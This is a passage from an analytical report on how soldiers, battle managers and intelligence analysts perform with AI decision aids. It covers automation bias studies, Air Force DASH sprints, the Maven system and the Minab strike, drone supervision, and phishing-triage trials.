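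The experiments also cannot show whether people trusted the robot because it was a robot, since they included no human adviser for comparison. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect. People reversed their decisions in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid that talked and gestured.

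Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". That suggests bad advice is less likely to lead people to kill than to lead them not to. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting and that future studies should include people with military or police experience.

Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues rebuilt the interface of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. The abstract of their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or resistance to AI advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Schneier (2026) reprints the abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

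*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

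Approval rates, unlike the error rates in the aircraft test, don't show whether people decided correctly. A lower approval rate for AI recommendations shows that people prefer the human source, which is a mistake only if the system is at least as reliable as the officers. The right approval rate depends on how many of the proposed strikes are lawful and based on sound intelligence. The extra detail made people treat the system's recommendations like those of human officers, which improves decisions if the recommendations are good and makes them worse if they are not.

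The experiments' results are more compatible than their headline findings suggest. Holbrook's participants and the Israeli personnel both resisted advice most when it pointed towards harming civilians. But the Israelis had a human source for comparison and were professionals judging the kind of decision their own armed forces make, while Holbrook's students were trying to remember which symbol they had seen a few seconds earlier.

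A low rate of automation bias can still let through many mistakes if the system produces enough recommendations. Shereshevsky worries more about this volume. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 5% of recommendations were wrong and reviewers approved one in ten of the wrong ones in both processes, the human-led process would lead to one wrongly approved target every two years, and the AI system to about 91 a year.

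### What officers say about trust

Another way to study reliance is to ask officers what would make them trust an AI system. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has done this with survey experiments that randomly vary the features of an imaginary system. Comparing the officers' answers shows how much each feature affects their trust, even if they could not have explained it themselves.

In a survey described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko asked service members whether they would be willing to work with an AI system, varying nine attributes, including how a military uses it, for what outcome and under what oversight. Another edition of the article (Lushenko, 2024) reports that they were generally doubtful about teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on the system's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and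 regulation.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate people for senior command, in October 2023. It asked about AI that advises on strategic decisions and again found that trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The officers were responding to descriptions, and the survey is now three years old, so the results are weak evidence of how officers regard the AI systems that armed forces have since adopted.

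These surveys show which features officers find reassuring, but they do not record any decisions in which an officer could have accepted or rejected advice. Lushenko (2023) reports in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, which is a reason not to infer from officers' trust in a system whether they would follow its advice. Someone may approve a system because a commander wants it or an adversary has one. An operator may also follow a system they distrust when there is no time for an alternative.

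*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a study of 62 US military cadets, also shows the gap between what people say and what they do. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command post with an adviser, a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. They then faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to the reverse.

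After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%) changed their answer. Yet cadets in the robot group often wrote that they did not trust the robot's moral judgement, and one explained, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the cadets with a human adviser questioned that person's basic capacity for moral reasoning.

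The groups were too small to reliably detect a moderate difference, and the cadets who wrote these comments may not be the ones who changed their answers. The study also had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds on their own. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. The dilemma has no right answer, so none of these changes count as automation bias. Still, some cadets dismissed the robot's morals in writing, even though cadets in their group changed their answers on its advice as often as others did on a human's.

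Evidence is mixed on whether people's attitudes to AI predict their errors. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI seemed more at risk of being misled by it. In the West Point comparison, trust in AI made no detectable difference to whether people followed wrong advice. Cadets were more likely than the public both to say AI has many beneficial uses and to call it dangerous, but much less likely to believe it is more accurate than people.

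Opinions about the particular adviser seem to matter more. Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot more often if they rated it as intelligent. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with above-average trust in AI considered whether the algorithm had finished its testing, while the rest largely ignored this.

### Why a better system can draw more bias

Armed forces want operators to consider how well an adviser has been tested, but doing so can lead them to accept wrong advice. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training. The study presents this as evidence of good calibration, since the cadets responded to information about quality. But the advice was wrong equally often in both cases, so the cadets were least guarded against wrong advice when they had been given the most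 reason to trust the source.

The same thing can happen with a system that really is more accurate. People have good reason to check it less, so each mistake it makes is more likely to get through. Suppose an older system makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and operators catch half of them, so 100 get through. A newer system makes only 20 mistakes, but operators have come to rely on it and catch one in five, so 16 get through. The newer system is much safer, but planners may underestimate its risk if they assume operators still catch half the mistakes and expect only 10 to get through.

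The experiments are also a limited guide to systems in use, because their advice was wrong about half the time and no armed force would knowingly field such a system. If people followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did (8.3%), a system that is wrong in 5% of cases would lead to about four commission errors in 1,000 decisions. But people who have watched a system get hundreds of answers right might well trust it more than cadets using an adviser for the first time, in which case the figure would be too low. The Horowitz and Kahn survey found that labelling an adviser as tested had only a small effect, under two percentage points, but participants read about the testing in a sentence and never saw the adviser build up a record.

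### Two air-defence accidents

People have died in air defence both because a crew acted against a system's correct data and because crews went along with a system's mistake. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system never identified the aircraft as an airliner, and the ship was tracking it as an assumed enemy. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded correct data, which showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code. The crew misread or misreported the data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile crews went along with their system's mistakes and shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

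The *Vincennes* case fits the laboratory definition of algorithm aversion only loosely, although it is often cited as an example of people overriding a machine that was right. A participant in the aircraft test reads a clear sentence of advice and decides whether to take it. The crew had no such advice, only correct data that they needed to read and pass on accurately while they believed they were under attack. The remedies also differ, because someone who distrusts a system needs evidence that it is accurate, while someone who misreads it needs a better display.

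The Patriot shootdowns began with a technical error. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and technical failures in which the missile system's automated tracking and the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones went wrong. Established practice favoured the automated settings, which helped the error go uncorrected. A test of individual bias would miss the effect of that practice.

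Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examine the Army's and Navy's air-defence incidents alongside accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and aircraft made by Boeing and Airbus. They argue that keeping a person in the loop is not enough to prevent such failures, and that organisations must address design and procedures as well as training. The two air-defence cases show why ordering crews to trust the system is inadequate. Such an order would not have helped the Navy crew, which misread the system's data, and it would have reinforced the practice in the Patriot batteries that helped kill the airmen.

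The aircraft test may also understate the risk at a real console, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that time to deliberate before the AI gives its advice could reduce excessive trust. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which methods that made people think harder reduced it. An air-defence operator often has no such time, because the system has already labelled the aircraft by the time the operator looks at it.

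A system's overall accuracy can mislead an operator about how far to trust a "hostile" label. Suppose a system tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones. It recognises every hostile aircraft and wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. It is right 99.9% of the time, but 10 of its 20 "hostile" labels are wrong. An operator who trusted those labels because of the 99.9% figure would fire on as many friendly aircraft as hostile ones. The operator needs to know how often a "hostile" label is correct, which depends on the number of friendly aircraft in the sky as well as on the software.

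## How do military planners and operators perform with AI?

Identifying an aircraft with the help of one piece of advice is a small part of military work. Planners also decide what to do about a target, which weapon to send and how to get it there, and AI tools can now propose hundreds of answers in an hour. The obvious way to test these tools is to score the plans people make with and without them.

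The US Air Force has run a public series of experiments that could show how operators perform with AI, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint lasts two weeks in Las Vegas. Software teams build tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try them out in simulated, unclassified scenarios. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each of the three sprints in 2025 focused on one of them.

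### The first two sprints

In the April 2025 DASH sprint, US and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as an enemy unit to strike or a friendly one to resupply. They first ran a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with prototypes that four companies and a team of military coders had built during the sprint. Henley (2025) reports in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that the average decision time of people using the prototypes fell seven-fold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

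The battle managers all did the run without AI first, so practice may explain part of the gain. By the second run, they had worked through one scenario and told the developers what they needed. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but having half the crews start with the tools would have shown how much practice contributed. The Air Force called the results an initial analysis and did not report the number of crews or the decision times.

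Some of these results are easy to misattribute. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that the software responded to twice as many problems, but Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems the humans could address. Of Cannon's three speed and volume figures, only the seven-fold one describes people and software working together.

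In the July 2025 sprint, six companies and one military team built tools that ranked the available weapons for a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate. Correcting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations by one company's tool from 70% to more than 90%.

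Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem, and if 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. In practice, operators look at the top of a ranked list, so the most useful measure would be how often the first few options are valid, which the Air Force has not published.

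The speed figures are also hard to reconcile. The project's new director, Col. John Ohlund, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. One participant, Senior Airman Besner Carranza, said the whole process had taken his crew about ten minutes without AI. A sixteenth of that is about 38 seconds, well above the official figure of under ten seconds, so the numbers probably cover different parts of the job. Even when software lists options in seconds, a crew still has to read them and choose one.

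The tools offered options the operators would not have considered. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems. This lack of training makes the software useful to him, but also makes its mistakes harder for him to spot. Another participant, Capt. Steven Mohan, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

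The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality, and Air Force researchers collected data on the operators' workload. The published figures, however, describe the software's output.

### The 97% and the 48%

The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the series' best-known result. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one military team. The task was to generate a full course of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that AI systems took under a minute and that 97% of the best system's output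 was valid.

Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave the operators an hour to solve them under pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified approximations instead of the real, classified performance data they normally use.

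The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best software did not. However, the company behind the 97% result had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use, so the result partly measures how well its staff prepared. A headquarters in a war would have to repeat this preparation each time the situation changed, and the one-minute figure does not include it.

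Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by about 7%. The real steps will differ in length, but speeding up one of them can't make the whole process 19 times faster.

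The comparison is also uneven because it compares the best tool with typical people. The Air Force did not publish validity figures for the other tools or the best crew, or the number of plans behind either percentage. If there were only a few dozen plans, the 97% score could easily have been several points lower in a repeat test, though chance is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap.

Even without these problems, the result cannot show augmentation or synergy, because it compares people with machines and doesn't measure them working together. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's output "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point. The team may have outperformed both people and software working alone if people improved those drafts, or done worse than the software if they damaged good plans.

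A rough calculation shows that the result would depend on what planners do when they distrust a plan. Suppose the best tool gives them 1,000 plans, of which 970 are valid, and they wrongly reject 5% of the valid plans and catch half of the 30 invalid ones. If they replace each rejected plan with one of their own, and 48% of those are valid, the team ends up with about 952 valid plans, fewer than the tool's 970. If they instead ask the tool for another plan, and its second attempt is as reliable as its first, they end up with about 983. The second figure is optimistic, because the tool may repeat its mistakes. Still, planners who doubt a plan on an unfamiliar problem may do better to ask for another than to write their own.

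A valid plan can satisfy every constraint on fuel, range and timing and still be a bad choice because it uses up missiles that the commander wants to keep for the next day. The Air Force wants people to keep the job of choosing between valid plans, which the published scores do not cover.

### Did people do better with the tools?

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH). Six companies and a military team built tools that passed their results from one step to the next. Members of the Space Force joined the battle managers, and both groups operated the software and looked for flaws in its logic. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Capt. Adam Sochia, who said that a week earlier one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six.

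That is the only published figure from MASH for people using the tools. It is one officer's recollection after a week of practice and has no accompanying error rate. An Air Force researcher said the volume and quality of the courses of action rose remarkably in the second week, but gave no figures. Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and that early trends matched the earlier sprints, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

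Accuracy matters more when tools work in sequence, because later tools build on earlier mistakes. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. If each is right 97% of the time, all three are right 91% of the time. Testing each tool separately, as in 2025, would miss this loss, and a person who checks only the final plan may not see where it went wrong.

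Another DASH took place in July 2026, according to a dated photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), and the official account followed in September. A Space Force member led a crew of battle managers through scenarios in which the rules for using force changed partway through. The researchers took measurements during runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, saying that a well-designed team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". The account includes no workload scores, times or error rates.

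| Event | What the tools did | Published for people alone | Published for the software | Published for people using the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggested possible actions | None | Over twice as many problems answered, three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate | Average decision time fell seven-fold |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Ranked weapons for a target | About 10 minutes (one participant) | Under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options, similar accuracy | None |
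| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generated courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool | None |
| MASH, May 2026 | Did all three in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes a task (one participant) | None | Five or six tasks in about the same time (same participant) |
| DASH, July 2026 | Supported a joint air and space crew | None | None | None |

The public evidence therefore shows that these tools generate options much faster than people do, and that crews using them probably decide faster. None of the accounts gives the share of valid decisions for people using the tools. The Air Force appears to have the data to calculate it, at least for the sprints that compared crews with and without the software.

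### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence in one display. It helps users find targets and pass them on for approval. By September 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgets.

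In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this with about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps, which deploys quickly in a crisis, developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, sometimes with live rounds against practice targets.

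Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. They studied how the Army and its contractors built the system, and left out details of its use because it was still in operation. The study gives no times or error rates to show what "matching" the 2003 cell meant. The 2003 cell was also working in a war, while the corps was in an exercise.

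Much of the saving may also come from the non-AI parts of Maven. Without the system, Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data, and requests moved through a largely manual process. Maven connects the data and sends each request along the chain of approval, while its image-recognition software highlights items for analysts to examine. A cell with good digital connections but no image recognition might also need far fewer than 2,000 people, so the 100-to-1 ratio is best read as an estimate for the whole redesign.

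The image recognition has been the weaker part. In tests reported in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts with the corps. The software may have improved since then, but the results show why a person had to confirm what it highlighted. Probasco describes a unit that noticed the algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

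Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if a second person had to check every decision. That may be enough time to confirm a tank in a clear image, but checking what a building is now used for could take much longer.

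### The 2026 campaign against Iran

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. When the war began, the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

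The number of strikes does not show how many of the targets were correct, and it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of a larger force or years of earlier target research. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now see them in minutes with possible targets marked. He also said the war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stockpile. Faster targeting makes this separate planning problem more pressing.

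The military also used AI in the campaign to warn aircrews. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence about threats into a cockpit or drone control station. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that a team of nine used AI tools to convert the information to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds. Conley said the command had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft, but he did not give the data.

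Conley described people as "on the loop", meaning they supervised without taking part in every step. Ohlund uses the phrase differently in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, for a person who still makes the final decision after a computer has prepared and ranked the choices. Conley's system delivers messages in two seconds, which leaves no time for a person to read and approve each one. That may be acceptable for warnings, since a false one might only send a crew on a detour. It would be much harder to defend for strikes, where people are supposed to decide each time.

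On the first day of the war, the United States also struck an elementary school in Minab with Tomahawk missiles. A UN fact-finding mission put the dead at 157, and UN and Iranian officials had earlier said at least 168. Most of the dead were children. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified that.

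No published official inquiry answers these questions. The Pentagon's investigation was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the public information comes from officials who described its findings to Bloomberg. In their account, the site had once been part of a military compound, and US intelligence records still listed it as one. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who work on protecting civilians.

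The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, these staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

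If this account is right, the staff made an omission error, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. A reviewer in the Minab case might understandably have agreed with the system, because both relied on the same outdated record. Rechecking that record would have added little, but a recent satellite image would have shown a playground and walls separating the school from the base.

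It remains unknown how people reviewed this target. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated role in the inquiry, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Neither statement shows who reviewed the school, how long they spent or what they saw. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied stale data, and both accounts could be true. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish what role the software played.

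The time available is only part of the explanation. Checking recent images of 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Whether that was feasible depends on how many trained staff Central Command had and when it received the target list, and neither is public. Nine days into the war, a Pentagon memo proposed making Maven a permanent programme, which would allow "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, according to Bloomberg (2026). Every combatant command now has the system, so those standards matter beyond Iran.

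### One person supervising several machines

In the Iran campaign, many people worked with one system. Armed forces also want one person to be in charge of several drones or other machines. The maximum number of machines one person can manage, which robotics researchers call "fan-out", depends on how long each machine can work unaided and how long it then needs a person's attention. If each drone works alone for an average of 54 seconds and then needs nine seconds of help, one operator can serve at most seven, since (54 + 9) ÷ 9 = 7.

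Real operators will manage fewer than this, because several drones can need help at once. If requests for help arrive at random and some take longer to handle than others, a standard queueing calculation for seven drones gives an average wait of about 14 seconds before the operator can start on a request, although the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time. Delays that matter in a fight can therefore occur even when the average workload looks comfortable. Switching between drones adds to these delays because the operator has to work out what each one has been doing.

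Software could help by telling the operator which machine needs attention. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tests such software on people supervising simulated drones, with and without its advice. The researchers recorded measures such as the area the drones covered, and participants filled out the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar strain. On average, participants believed they could manage 7.54 drones with the advice and 6.83 without it.

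This is weak evidence that the advice lets operators watch more drones. The figures are participants' own estimates, and someone who feels supported may overestimate how many drones they can watch. The difference is about two-thirds of a drone, and its p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the advice could only help. A two-sided test would give about 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Everyone also went through the scenarios in the same order. A better test would add drones one at a time until the operator's performance fell.

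How many machines one operator can handle also depends on how often the machines fail. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting could lock on to fewer than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. If an operator sends five attack drones at once and each has an independent 50% chance of finding its target unaided, at least two will need the operator in about 81% of attacks. If they need help in the same few seconds, the operator can guide only one.

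It is risky to plan crew sizes from trials in which the software works well. An operator might comfortably supervise five drones in clear weather against visible targets but manage only one or two when the enemy hides, jams the drones' signals or changes tactics. The operator's workload then rises as the software becomes less reliable, leaving less time to check each recommendation.

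## How do intelligence analysts perform with AI?

Intelligence analysts usually have more time than air-defence operators but less reliable information. The reports they use conflict, repeat one another and sometimes come from people who mean to deceive. Their conclusions are also hard to score because the right answer may never become known, and few researchers have run controlled tests on analysts. Much of the measured evidence therefore comes from forecasters and cyber defence analysts, who usually learn sooner whether they were right.

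### The Bundeswehr experiment

The test closest to an analyst's real job took place at the German armed forces' university in Munich. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave soldiers half an hour to answer a commander's questions about the sarin attack that killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The American, British, French and German governments said Syrian aircraft had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said the aircraft had hit an insurgent gas store or factory with conventional bombs.

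The researchers recruited 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security, and excluded one for technical reasons. All the soldiers worked from the same 50 news articles. About a third of the articles dealt with the attack directly, a third mentioned it in passing, and a third were unrelated to it but also contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

The researchers randomly assigned 14 of the 29 soldiers to use three AI functions in a tool called deepCOM. It answered questions asked in ordinary language, with links to the source texts, shortened the articles to between a third and a half of their length, and tagged the times, places, organisations and people in them. The other 15 soldiers had the same interface without the AI. Their search ranked articles by how often the keywords appeared, which is usually the only kind of text search a military analyst has. They saw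 the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary and had no tags.

For the first 25 minutes, the soldiers answered each of 21 questions in a few key points and had to cite a source for every answer. For the last five minutes, they rated how likely various statements about the attack were and how confident they were in their own judgement. Seven experienced military analysts produced the answer key by doing the same work without AI or a time limit, which took them 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

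The soldiers with AI scored over six and a half points higher on average and were ahead on 20 of the 21 questions. Their estimates of likelihood were closer to the experts', but they were no more confident than the soldiers without AI. Their lead was clearest on questions with a short factual answer, such as a number or the name of a group, and was not statistically significant on questions that called for an argument. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helps less as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

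That is plausible, but the data are too limited to confirm it. With groups of 14 and 15, a test will usually detect a difference only if the averages are about one standard deviation apart, so the researchers would probably have missed a moderate benefit on the harder questions. Two of the three blocks of questions without a clear advantage also came late, when both groups were running out of time, so the design cannot separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of being rushed.

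Two of the questions rested on false premises. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. The other asked what signs pointed to a conventional explosion without a release of gas, when there were none. The AI search got both wrong. The researchers explain that a language model always finds some passage that could answer the question, even when the texts contain no answer. A commander could have read that an ally joined the strike when none had.

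The soldiers may have handled this better than the tool did. Since the AI group scored lower on only one question, it must have outscored the group without AI on at least one of the two traps. Some soldiers may have read the cited article and noticed the mistake, or the group without AI may have done worse because it ran short of time.

The experiment as a whole has other limits. The participants were students aged 20 to 33 working on a single case. The researchers scored their answers against the experts' answers, so a soldier who used the AI to find something the experts had missed got no credit for it. They did not score the AI on its own, so the result shows augmentation but cannot show synergy. The tool also predates December 2024, when the paper first appeared as a preprint.

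One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German company that develops language models. The paper calls deepCOM proprietary but doesn't name its maker, so readers cannot tell whether it is an Aleph Alpha product. The authors declare no commercial conflict of interest.

The paper's claim about speed is weaker still. It compares the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes with the AI group's 30 minutes and infers that AI could save time, but the researchers imposed the 30-minute limit on both groups of soldiers. The better evidence that AI speeds up the work is that the AI group found more of the answers than the other group in the same time.

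Three soldiers gave up on the tool's tags after seeing errors such as people labelled as places, and several overlooked the map and colour coding because the tool offered so much else. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of tool fatigue. They advise the service to choose few tools and prefer those that fit the way analysts already work. They also argue that analysts who know the limits of a system's data can anticipate its errors, and the two traps are good examples of errors an analyst could learn to expect. These are expert recommendations, as the RAND team studied processes and technology and did not test any analysts.

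### Forecasting

Many intelligence judgements are forecasts, which can be scored once the outcome is known. The IARPA competition described earlier relied mostly on statistical models, but research has since moved to language models. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which forecasters with language-model assistants were 23% more accurate, and adds that the assistants did not make people's forecasts more alike.

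AI has meanwhile become a strong forecaster on its own. Earlier results were mixed, and *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites a public tournament in which human experts still beat AI systems by a wide margin. But in November 2025, the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was statistically level with superforecasters, people with an unusually consistent record of accurate predictions, on the widely used ForecastBench test. Models have improved since.

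A person can still add something to an equally good or better forecaster, because two forecasts can be averaged. In most of the tasks discussed so far, the person had to choose between two answers. Suppose a person and an AI have the same average squared error, *E*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. Then:

squared error of the average = *E* × (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts the squared error by 20%. Even if the person's squared error were 1.5 times the AI's, the simple average would still be slightly better than the AI alone.

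This benefit depends on the person forecasting independently. Someone who reads the AI's forecast first will tend to move towards it, which raises the correlation between their errors. If that correlation rose to 0.9 and the person's squared error were still one and a half times the AI's, the average forecast would have a squared error about 18% higher than the AI's alone. Analysts should therefore write down their own forecasts before looking at the AI's.

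Forecasting tests also make any method that needs a clear answer look better than it is, because their questions have a deadline and a definite outcome. Analysts, by contrast, often have to decide which question matters and explain an event that has already happened.

### Cyber defence analysts

The best measurements of how AI changes an analyst's decisions come from security operations centres, the units that monitor an organisation's networks. Analysts there sort through alerts, many of them false.

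Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 professional security analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent used in the study. The agent labels each email malicious or safe and explains why. Each analyst sorted 25 emails. Fifty-two analysts had no AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labelled malicious at the front of the queue. The other 59 got the emails in the same order without knowing that an AI had arranged them.

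The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the sample, so Bono planted some. Each queue included one safe email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled safe, each with a plausible reason adapted from another email. The analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that "malicious" verdicts were 80% accurate and "safe" verdicts were 95% accurate.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Error rate without the agent | Error rate with the agent |
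|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | Called the email safe | 18% | 12% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Called the email malicious | 48% | 54% |
| "Safe", correctly | Called the email malicious | 35% | 14% |
| "Safe", wrongly | Called the email safe | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts did not simply accept the agent's judgement when it flagged an email as malicious, but they were less vigilant when it labelled one safe. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly labelled safe, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Each analyst saw one such email, so these rates are roughly 26 misses out of 56 and 9 out of 52.

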